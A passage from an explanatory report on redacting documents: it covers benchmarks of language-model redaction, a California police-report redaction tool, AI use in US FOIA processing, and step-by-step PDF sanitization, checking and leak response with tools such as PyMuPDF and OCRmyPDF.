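GPT-5-mini's two rewrites gave the highest security score in the study, but they left almost a fifth of the sensitive facts and removed more than 60% of the harmless ones. Repeated rewriting did not help every model. GPT-4.1-nano had removed slightly less after the second rewrite than after the first. GPT-4.1-mini needed seven rewrites to do slightly better than GPT-5 did with two.

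For courts and agencies, the masking scores matter most, because nobody can reword a contract or a government record before releasing it. Rewriting can also add false statements. Jeon and colleagues found that 3.4% of the statements in GPT-4.1's rewritten texts had no support in the original. That rate may be acceptable in a research dataset, but it is hardly acceptable in evidence.

The low masking scores may partly reflect the method, which relied on keyword matching. A model that could black out whole sentences might do better. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may score higher. GPT-4.1-mini may have made the redactions look slightly worse than they were, since the Enron and Clinton emails are public and it could have memorized some of the deleted facts. However, in a check using texts with the evidence for a statement removed, it wrongly judged only 2.6% of the statements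 to be still inferable.

### When people disagree about what is sensitive

*REDACTIONBENCH* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at how to decide what to redact. It labels sensitive passages in 200 documents, ranging from tax forms and medical notes to server logs. Passages labelled mandatory, such as passwords, are unsafe to share in any context. Whether passages labelled contextual are safe to share depends on the circumstances. For example, a sales figure in a quarterly report may be harmless unless the words "internal memo" appear at the top.

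They then asked 85 American adults with university degrees to redact these documents without seeing the labels. On average, the participants redacted 89.4% of the mandatory passages and 47.7% of the contextual ones. The benchmark has no correct answer for contextual passages, so the second figure is not an error rate. Individual participants ranged from redacting hardly any contextual passages to redacting all of them.

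This disagreement makes any single accuracy score hard to interpret. Of the passages that at least two participants judged, 590 were mandatory and 1,928 were contextual. A tool that hid every mandatory passage and nothing else would find 100% of the sensitive passages if the answer key listed only the mandatory ones, but 23% if it listed both kinds. A vendor's claim of 95% accuracy therefore means little unless the buyer knows who wrote the answer key and would have marked the same passages.

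Brynjólfsson and colleagues deal with the problem by leaving contextual choices almost entirely out of their score:

```
score = mandatory passages covered /
        (all mandatory passages
         + penalties for partly covered contextual passages
         + penalties for hiding harmless text)
```

Suppose the letter contains two mandatory items, a password and an account number, and the benchmark treats the settlement amount as contextual. A model that covers both mandatory items scores 2/2, or 1, whether it hides the whole amount or leaves it visible. If it covers only half the amount, the score drops to 2/2.5, or 0.8. The score measures whether the model redacts cleanly, but not whether it hides or shows the settlement amount as the sender wanted.

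By this measure, the most capable models averaged 0.81 on the documents that people had also redacted, while the participants' majority choices scored 0.77. The participants lost points mainly by redacting imprecisely and hiding too much. They were not trained reviewers, so the result does not show that models outperform an experienced records officer. The same class of models averaged 0.71 on all 200 documents, which included code and logs. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a much smaller model built to find personal details, scored 0.58.

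Neither benchmark measures whether the finished file still contains the redacted text. RedacBench uses plain text for both input and output. Most of RedactionBench's source documents were PDFs, but the researchers extracted the text first, mainly with PDFMiner, and scored the characters that each model chose to hide. A product could get a perfect score on either benchmark and still leave the text in the file, covered only by drawn boxes.

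Running an extractor on the files a redaction tool saves tests whether the redacted text can still be recovered. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko did this with 11 tools. A company buying an AI redaction tool needs the same kind of test, regardless of its model's score.

### Police reports in California

California requires prosecutors to make an initial decision about charges from a police report that does not mention names, race or skin colour. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, describe bc2, a free program they built to remove these details. Prosecutors used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

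The program first converts the whole report to text with Microsoft's text recognition software. GPT-4.1 then finds the officers' narrative, and a second request to GPT-4.1 replaces the details with labels such as "[Victim 3]". The prosecutor receives this new text instead of the original file with boxes on it, so no one can extract the removed text from under the boxes. This method makes deletion simple, but it would not suit a court exhibit, whose layout and exact form matter.

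Walia and colleagues tested bc2 on 1,067 police reports from 88 jurisdictions. They used GPT-5.5 to look for missed details and corrected for its mistakes using a human check of 103 documents. In 3.3% of the reports, bc2 missed at least one detail that the law requires prosecutors' offices to remove. It missed a name in 2.1% of the reports, while OpenAI's Privacy Filter missed one in 66.6%.

The contrast is less extreme than it looks, because one missed name counts as a failure for the entire narrative. If a report mentioned names 50 times and a tool had a 98% chance of catching each one, it would still miss at least one name in 64% of such reports. bc2 also had an advantage, because the researchers had improved its instructions using the same reports they then tested it on. They warn that its measured error rate may therefore be too low.

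The prosecutors' offices reported incomplete redaction in 0.698% of the reports that bc2 processed. That figure seems to include 93,091 cases from Los Angeles, which gave no breakdown of its failures. Without Los Angeles, the rate is about 1.6%. Both rates count only the misses that somebody noticed and reported. Contra Costa County reported 678 misses in about 17,800 processed cases, while San Luis Obispo County reported two in 10,737. It seems more likely that the offices checked or recorded mistakes differently than that the same software worked so much better in one county.

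Existing redactions also caused errors. Many of the police reports came from public records requests and already had black boxes over names. The boxes often prevented the text recognition software from reading a line as continuous text, and the errors spread to later steps. The study does not trace an individual case, but if a box splits a sentence and its parts end up in the wrong order, a model may be unable to tell whether "Will" is a name or a verb.

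The researchers excluded these reports from the main test, partly because names that were already covered would have made bc2 look better. The 3.3% therefore doesn't apply to previously redacted documents. These are common in public records work, where an agency may have to redact a file that another agency has already partly redacted.

The study also shows that a model can follow a redaction rule well and still leave in details that help reveal a person's race, because the rule doesn't list them. Walia and colleagues estimated how well someone could tell from a report whether the person arrested was white, using a measure on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Full reports scored 0.821, and removing everything the law lists lowered the score to 0.702. When they also removed addresses, other place details, hairstyles and eye colour, as bc2 is meant to do, it fell to 0.627.

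### Public records requests

US federal agencies received a record 1.7 million requests under the Freedom of Information Act in the 2025 fiscal year, a million more than a decade earlier. The backlog was also the largest ever, according to Adam Marshall's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Even a simple request to the Department of Education took an average of 171 days.

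For MuckRock's *Two years of government reports hint at future of AI in FOIA*, volunteers read agencies' official reports from 2023 and 2024 and found that a few agencies were already testing AI on the problem. The National Archives' *2026 NexGen FOIA Tech 3.0 Showcase* invited agencies to a May 2026 event about AI tools for processing requests, including tools that collect records for redaction review.

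The Washington Post found a larger plan in documents on the code-sharing site GitHub and reported it in September 2026, according to bdnews24's *ঝক্কি কমাতে নথি সম্পাদনায় এআই ব্যবহার করবে মার্কিন সরকার* (2026). US Customs and Border Protection would use Google's AI tools to suggest redactions, and staff would review the files before release. 24matins' *L'IA va aider l'État américain à noircir ses documents* (2026) reports that the agency's parent, the Department of Homeland Security, expected to use the tools on more than 10% of requests by the end of September, or about 100,000 to 140,000 documents. The Department of the Interior uses Microsoft tools to find messages between lawyers and clients, and the Justice Department uses a product called aiWARE to redact video.

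The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is also testing AI for processing Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests (Robles, *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website*, 30 November 2026). In one run, the system processed 13,089 pages in just over eight hours and made 148,813 redactions, according to HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview*. The department reports an error rate below 5% and says the system missed no names, personal addresses or identifying numbers in the pages people checked.

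These figures are good evidence of speed but weaker evidence of accuracy. A system could catch every name by blacking out every page, so catching every name does not show that it redacts only what it should. The 5% could refer to pages, documents or individual redactions. If it refers to redactions, that run could contain as many as 7,400 mistakes. The figures also do not show whether the redacted words are gone from the released files.

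HHS also says analysts review and approve every suggestion. At five seconds each, checking 148,813 redactions would take about 207 hours, or more than five working weeks for one person. Analysts could save time by approving similar redactions together, but then one wrong decision could affect thousands of passages. The eight hours of processing do not include this review, so the time saved depends on how carefully people do it.

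AI could also make redactions more consistent. The HHS system identifies duplicates, which could help an agency redact every copy the same way and avoid mismatches like those in the Epstein files. A wrong choice would then be repeated in every copy, although one repeated mistake may be easier to correct than hundreds of unrelated ones.

Critics worry most that AI tools will lead agencies to withhold more. *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents* (Dent, 2026) raises this possibility, and a University of Florida expert cited by 24matins warns that the tools could become a powerful means of increasing secrecy. There is no direct evidence yet that they have increased it, but the worry is reasonable. The law requires agencies to release what is not exempt, and the models in RedacBench generally removed more harmless facts as they removed more sensitive ones. Staff who review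 the suggestions also have more reason to add a redaction than to reject one, because an official who overlooks a name may face a scandal, while a requester usually can't tell that a black bar covers something harmless.

The Justice Department has not issued guidance on using AI for these requests, although a subcommittee of the federal advisory committee on the act called for it in 2024. Marshall proposes sorting the tasks by risk. Mistakes do little harm in low-risk tasks, such as acknowledging a request or removing duplicates. He also proposes that agencies test whether a tool helps them release as much non-exempt information as possible, as quickly as possible. An agency could have experienced staff process a sample of requests without the tool, then compare how much text each method withholds.

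## What should a workflow do before a model reads a file?

After a person or a model has chosen the passages to redact, someone still has to delete them and keep the old version away from the system that will read the file. Suppose the sender of the settlement letter wants to add it to a company chatbot without revealing the amount. On the page, the settlement line and the sentence about the 20,000 euros due in March reveal the amount. The PDF also has the title "Settlement 40000", and a colleague has attached the comment "can we go above 40,000?"

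### The steps in order

1. Put the original in a folder that only a few people can open, and work on a copy. The chatbot's software should have no access to that folder, because an automatic indexer reads everything it can reach. Write down who redacted what, when and why. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office expects such records, according to Pdftools.
2. List every place in the file that can hold text, such as comments, bookmarks, properties, attachments, layers and OCR text. pikepdf's *Sanitizing PDFs*, part of the manual for a Python library, adds page thumbnails, the search index that Acrobat can embed, and private data that editing programs store for their own use. Any of these can still hold the old content after someone edits the page.
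3. Remove the chosen passages from every place on the list. In the letter, that means two passages, the title and the comment.
4. Build a new file instead of saving changes to the old one, so that earlier versions and unused objects stay behind.
5. If the new file needs a text layer, run OCR on it now. OCR reads only what the page shows, so it can't bring back text that is no longer there.
6. Create the extracted text, index entries and summaries from the new file alone, and don't let users search them yet.
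7. Check the new file and everything made from it. Then record the file's checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
8. Release the file if its checksum still matches, and open the index to users. If anyone edits the file later, even to add a page number, repeat the checks.

### What happens in the wrong order

If OCR runs on a scanned letter before redaction, a line about a settlement stays in the text layer even after someone blacks it out in the image. The safest fix is to delete the whole text layer and run OCR again on the redacted image, because the stored words may not line up with the black bar, and deleting only the words under it could miss some.

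Indexing the letter before redacting it causes a similar problem. If the indexer skips files whose names are already in the index, replacing the PDF with a redacted version will leave the original text there.

It is also a mistake to turn the page into an image and then cover the line with a box drawn in a comment tool. The words are part of a picture, so a text extractor won't find them, but anyone with a PDF editor can move the box and read them.

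Companies often scan incoming files for malware first, which is sensible if the scanner runs on their own computers. Wyatt noticed copies of the Epstein PDFs turning up on malware analysis sites such as Hybrid Analysis. Those files were already public, but a company that uploads a confidential letter to such a site might publish the original before anyone has redacted it.

### Deleting text inside the PDF

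One way to build the clean file is to delete the passages from the PDF's own instructions and keep the rest of the page as it was. This short script does so with PyMuPDF:

```
import pymupdf

doc = pymupdf.open("letter-copy.pdf")
for page in doc:
    for secret in ["Settlement: 40,000 euros", "20,000 euros"]:
        for area in page.search_for(secret):
            page.add_redact_annot(area, text="[redacted]")
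    page.apply_redactions()
doc.scrub()                               # remove hidden data
doc.save("letter-clean.pdf", garbage=3)   # drop unused objects
```

The script marks each passage, deletes the text in the marked areas and prints a label in the gap. Without the label, PyMuPDF would leave only a white space, which a text-only model can't detect.

According to the *Page* section of its manual, PyMuPDF deletes every character whose bounding box overlaps the marked area at all. If the lines are close together, it may also delete letters from the line above or below. Deleting too much is safer than deleting too little, but the lost letters matter in a contract or a court exhibit.

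The last line of the script matters because `garbage` defaults to 0, which leaves unused objects in the file. PyMuPDF's guarantee that the text is physically gone applies only if the user saves with a suitable `garbage` setting. Garbage collection can't be combined with incremental saving, which PyMuPDF's *Document* notes may be needed for a file with verified digital signatures, because saving to a new file would invalidate them. A properly redacted copy of a signed letter will therefore lose its valid signature, which is another reason to keep the original.

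Scans need extra care. By default, `apply_redactions` blanks the covered pixels in a new copy of the image, but the old image stays in the file if another page still uses it. The `scrub` function can also apply redactions, but it leaves images unchanged by default. A developer who marked the areas and then ran `scrub` with its default settings would delete the OCR text but keep the picture of the words. The manual is also inconsistent about the image settings. On one function's page, 1 removes the image and 2 blanks the pixels, while the other function's page reverses these meanings.

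The script still leaves the amount in the file, in the colleague's comment "can we go above 40,000?" `apply_redactions` does not touch other annotations, and `scrub` removes replies to comments but not the comments themselves. The options for `scrub` don't mention bookmarks either, and redacted text from the AstraZeneca contract leaked through its bookmarks.

PDF Oxide has a function that only draws a box and a separate set of redaction functions that delete the covered characters and report how many they removed. For the letter, the count should be about 36. A count of zero would mean that there was no text under the box, as in a plain scan, or that the box was in the wrong place.

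pikepdf warns that no purely programmatic tool working on a PDF's structure can reliably redact it. One reason is that a PDF may draw a phrase in several pieces, so a search of the instructions never finds it whole. PyMuPDF largely avoids this problem because it searches the assembled text and deletes by position. But the manual also points out that copies can sit in many other places, and the forgotten comment shows that this objection is sound.

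### Turning every page into an image

Rasterizing replaces all the text and shapes on a page with a single image. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Dangerzone* describes a free program that does this, which journalists use to open files that may contain malware. In an isolated sandbox with no network access, the program converts the document to a PDF and then turns each page into a list of pixel colours. It builds a new PDF from those colours. In Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Making electronic documents safer to work with*, Micah Lee, who developed the program, compares the process to printing a document and scanning it back in.

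Dangerzone copies only pixel colours into the new file, which leaves out comments, hidden layers, attachments and earlier versions. It can then run OCR to add a text layer.

Dangerzone does not choose or draw redactions. Pyrgiotis (2026), one of its developers, recommends covering the text with opaque black bars before flattening the document into images. The badly redacted letter already has a rectangle drawn over the settlement line, so that line would come out of Dangerzone properly redacted, but the sentence about 20,000 euros would still be there.

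In a comparison of tools, Pyrgiotis gives Dangerzone only a partial mark for redactions, probably because the program preserves whatever is visible, including words that show through a translucent bar.

A second program, OCRmyPDF, does the whole job with one command:

```
ocrmypdf --force-ocr letter-boxed.pdf letter-clean.pdf
```

Turning every page into an image and adding fresh OCR text discards items such as scripts, attachments, form fields, annotations and the old text layer, according to pikepdf. Its list does not include the title or bookmarks, so the sender should check whether "Settlement 40000" is still in the new file's properties.

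### Which method to use

| | Deleting text inside the PDF | Turning pages into images |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover data | Anything the user or the tool overlooks | Very little beyond the visible page, apart from file properties |
| Letter-width clues | Often exact | Less precise, but still there |
| File size | Roughly unchanged | Usually larger |
| Screen readers | Can keep headings and reading order | OCR text at best, unless someone adds structure |
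| Accuracy of the text | Original characters | OCR mistakes |

The increase in size varies a lot. One Epstein court exhibit grew about tenfold when the Justice Department replaced it with page images. Wyatt's figures for the main release work out to about 310 KB per page for the first seven data sets, which include one video, and 61 KB per page for the PDFs in the eighth. OpenAI accepts up to 50 MB of files per request, enough for about 160 pages at the larger size or 800 at the smaller.

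Screen readers, which read documents aloud for blind people, rely on tags that mark headings, tables and the reading order. Wyatt points out that none of the PDFs in the first seven Epstein data sets had tags, so none could meet the accessibility standards. Redacting a PDF by deleting the text inside it can preserve the tags. But tags can also contain alternative text for screen readers to speak, which needs redacting too.

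OCR mistakes affect both people and models. distillpdf's *OCR for scanned PDFs*, the documentation for a small conversion tool, says that the free program Tesseract gets about 95% of characters right and that a slower vision model gets about 97%. At 95%, a page with 2,000 characters would have about 100 mistakes. If the mistakes were independent, a six-character amount such as "15,000" would contain an error 26% of the time at 95% accuracy and 17% at 97%. These accuracy figures are the tool's own estimates for scanned pages, and images made from a clean born-digital letter should be easier to read.

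A model that receives the page image along with the OCR text can sometimes correct OCR mistakes, although models often rely on the wrong text instead of the image. If a retrieval index holds only OCR text, a search for "15,000" would miss a passage where OCR had read the number as "l5,000".

For most confidential files, it makes sense to delete the passages first and then turn the pages into images. The images will not include any hidden copy that the deletion missed, and the deletion leaves no words to show through a slightly transparent bar. When the page has to stay accessible, it is better to use the NSA's method of replacing the passages in the original Word file and exporting a new, tagged PDF.

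For truly sensitive documents, pikepdf's documentation still recommends the old method of printing the pages, blacking out the text with a marker and scanning them, but the ink has to be opaque. Pyrgiotis cites a 2023 case in which marker pen failed to hide information in scanned Sony documents.

### Sending the model only page images

A user with a single question about a letter may not want to build a clean file. It is quicker to send the model only pictures of the pages, but the user has to take screenshots or convert the pages to images first, because the large providers also extract the text of an uploaded PDF.

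Converting each page to an image makes most hiding techniques harmless, if the conversion program draws annotations and respects layer settings. The model will not receive text under an opaque box, white or invisible text, anything outside the visible page, or earlier versions of the file.

Page images do not help with translucent marker or slightly off-white text, since a model may be able to read letters that a person barely notices. They also preserve the measurable width of the gap and any clues in the visible text, such as the sentence about the half payment.

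Sending pages as images can use fewer tokens than uploading the PDF. Anthropic estimates that the text of a PDF page typically takes 1,500 to 3,000 tokens, on top of those for the page image. Leaving out the text of a 100-page file would save 150,000 to 300,000 tokens.

The drawback is that the model has to read every digit from pixels. Google's cloud service lists a default resolution of 560 tokens for PDFs, far fewer than Anthropic's estimate for the text alone. The two companies count tokens differently, but a dense page of small print may lose detail at that setting. Users can crop the page into sections and enlarge them, or raise the resolution, which costs more.

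Sending images also protects only that one request. The faulty PDF is still in the company's folder, and the next colleague may upload it unchanged. If the company wants the letter in a retrieval index, it needs text, so it has to run OCR on the images and build a clean file anyway. Sending images is most useful to a recipient who can't redact somebody else's letter but wants to avoid reading what is under its redaction bars.

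### Checking the result

The most direct check is to search the new file for the secret. The sender should list every form it might take, such as "40,000", "40000", "40.000" and "forty thousand", and do the same for the half payment. This list is as confidential as the letter, so it belongs in the restricted folder, and the search should run on the company's own computers.

The sender should first search the original file for "40,000". If the search misses the amount there, finding nothing in the new file is no evidence that the amount is gone.

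The search has to cover both the extracted text and the file's internal data. Wyatt warns that simple searches can miss text in compressed parts of a PDF. PyMuPDF can save a decompressed test copy with the option `expand=255`, but characters may still appear as numeric codes. The page numbers in the Epstein files, for example, look like ordinary text on the page but are stored as hexadecimal digits. An extractor translates such codes into letters but ignores unused objects that a raw search can find.

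The next check compares the extracted text with OCR of the page, as PhantomLint does, but covers all the words instead of just suspicious ones. Besides hidden text, it can expose words in a picture, which the first search could not find because they appear only in the OCR text. A person can quickly resolve the false alarms for one letter, but not for an archive.

These checks are worth repeating with software that uses a different PDF library. Wyatt ran two common utilities, both called pdfinfo, on the 4,085 Epstein PDFs. One reported that 3,875 of them used version 1.5 of the format, and the other reported 267. The second program had ignored version information stored in incremental updates. The version number was unimportant, but a program that ignores part of an update could miss something more serious.

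Finally, the sender should check the file's properties, including both places where a PDF can store its title and author, and look for earlier versions. Each saved version normally ends with the marker `%%EOF`. The first Epstein file had three of these markers, one for the original and two for later updates. A newly built letter should have one, or two if the software optimized it for web viewing.

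The table shows which checks should find the 40,000 euros in five versions of the letter. It assumes that the sender has removed the sentence about the half payment from all five versions, and the comment from all but the script's output.

| Version of the letter | Search of extracted page text | Comparison with OCR | Detector for rectangles over text | Search of earlier versions | Inspection of comments and properties |
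|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black rectangle drawn over the line | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Line deleted, file saved incrementally | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Scan blackened after OCR | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Output of the PyMuPDF script | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scan with a translucent marker, then OCR | Usually no | Usually no | No | No | No |

In the last case, someone has to look at the page with the brightness and contrast turned up. A person should look at every page anyway, because a search for known secrets can't find a name that isn't on the list.

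These checks don't show whether the chatbot is reading the right file. To test that, the company can take a harmless letter and hide an invented phrase, such as "blue heron 7313", in a comment, in white text, under a box and in an earlier version. It should then run the letter through the whole workflow. If a search of the index or a question to the chatbot brings up the phrase, some step is reading text it shouldn't. The phrase is worthless to anyone else, so the company can safely send it to an outside provider.

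### After a leak

If the settlement figure gets out, the company should first withdraw the file and pause automatic indexing so the software does not read it again. It should then copy the access records and stored prompts to the restricted folder. These show who opened the letter and which conversations received the passage. If a lawsuit is under way, a lawyer should confirm what the company may delete.

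Deletion should start with the faulty file, then move to the extracted text, index entries, cached copies and summaries. If someone deletes the index entry first, the indexer may rebuild it from the file. The working logs should be deleted last because they help trace reworded summaries.

The company also has to ask recipients to delete the letter and anything their software made from it, including AI summaries and index entries. The request should identify the file by name and date and must not repeat the amount. Only some recipients will have a professional or contractual duty to comply. If the leak exposed a password or an account number, the owner should change it at once, even if the recipients promise to delete the letter.

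An AI provider deletes its copies of a file on its own schedule. The main terms for developers, as of late 2026, are on OpenAI's data controls page, in Anthropic's *API and data retention*, and in Google's *Data logging and sharing* and *Abuse monitoring*.

| Provider | Prompts and answers | Files and other stored data |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days in abuse logs, and at least 30 days by default in its Responses service | Files and search indexes stay until the customer deletes them |
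| Anthropic | 30 days for its newest models, otherwise not kept by default | Files stay until deletion or a set expiry date, and batch jobs for 29 days |
| Google (Gemini API) | 55 days for abuse monitoring, plus up to 55 days in the developer's own logs | Logs saved as a dataset have no time limit |

Each company makes exceptions. Anthropic may keep a flagged conversation for up to two years. Google Cloud, which has separate terms, stores prompts logged for abuse monitoring for up to 90 days. Anthropic's general help page gives 30 days for ordinary developer use and, unlike the newer page, doesn't distinguish between models, so a cautious customer would assume 30 days for all of them.

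Deletion can also be delayed. OpenAI removes a search index from its servers 30 days after the customer deletes it. If the company deletes its index on 5 December, the settlement line could remain on OpenAI's servers until 4 January.

Some customers have a "zero data retention" agreement, under which the provider does not store prompts and answers. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the agreement does not cover documents uploaded through the separate file service, so a customer who relied on it might not think to delete the letter.

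Google's developer logs are easy to overlook. Google turns logging on by default for the main types of request in projects created since 26 October 2026. Developers can turn it off or shorten the retention period to seven days, but existing logs can still contain the letter.

A court can also stop a provider from deleting data. OpenAI removes deleted business conversations within 30 days "unless we are legally required to retain them". In 2025, a US court ordered the company to preserve chats for a copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times.

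Once a letter has been on a public website, the Wayback Machine or a malware analysis site may have saved a copy. The company can ask those sites to remove it, but it can't delete copies that strangers have downloaded.

The company also cannot remove the settlement figure from a model that has trained on it. The risk is lower for business customers, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not normally train on data from their paid developer services, but customers can agree to it. Google, for example, offers up to 50% off some Gemini models in return for permission to use the data for product improvement and machine learning, and tells those customers not to submit sensitive information. A developer who accepted the offer may not have known that the letter still contained the line of text under its black bar.

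Consumer accounts have different terms. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks company policies, interprets OpenAI's privacy policy to mean that deletion requests don't cover content the company has already separated from a user's account for training. This is a third party's interpretation, so anyone affected should check the current policy. If the interpretation is correct, a colleague who pasted the letter into a personal account could delete the conversation and still leave the settlement line in the training data.
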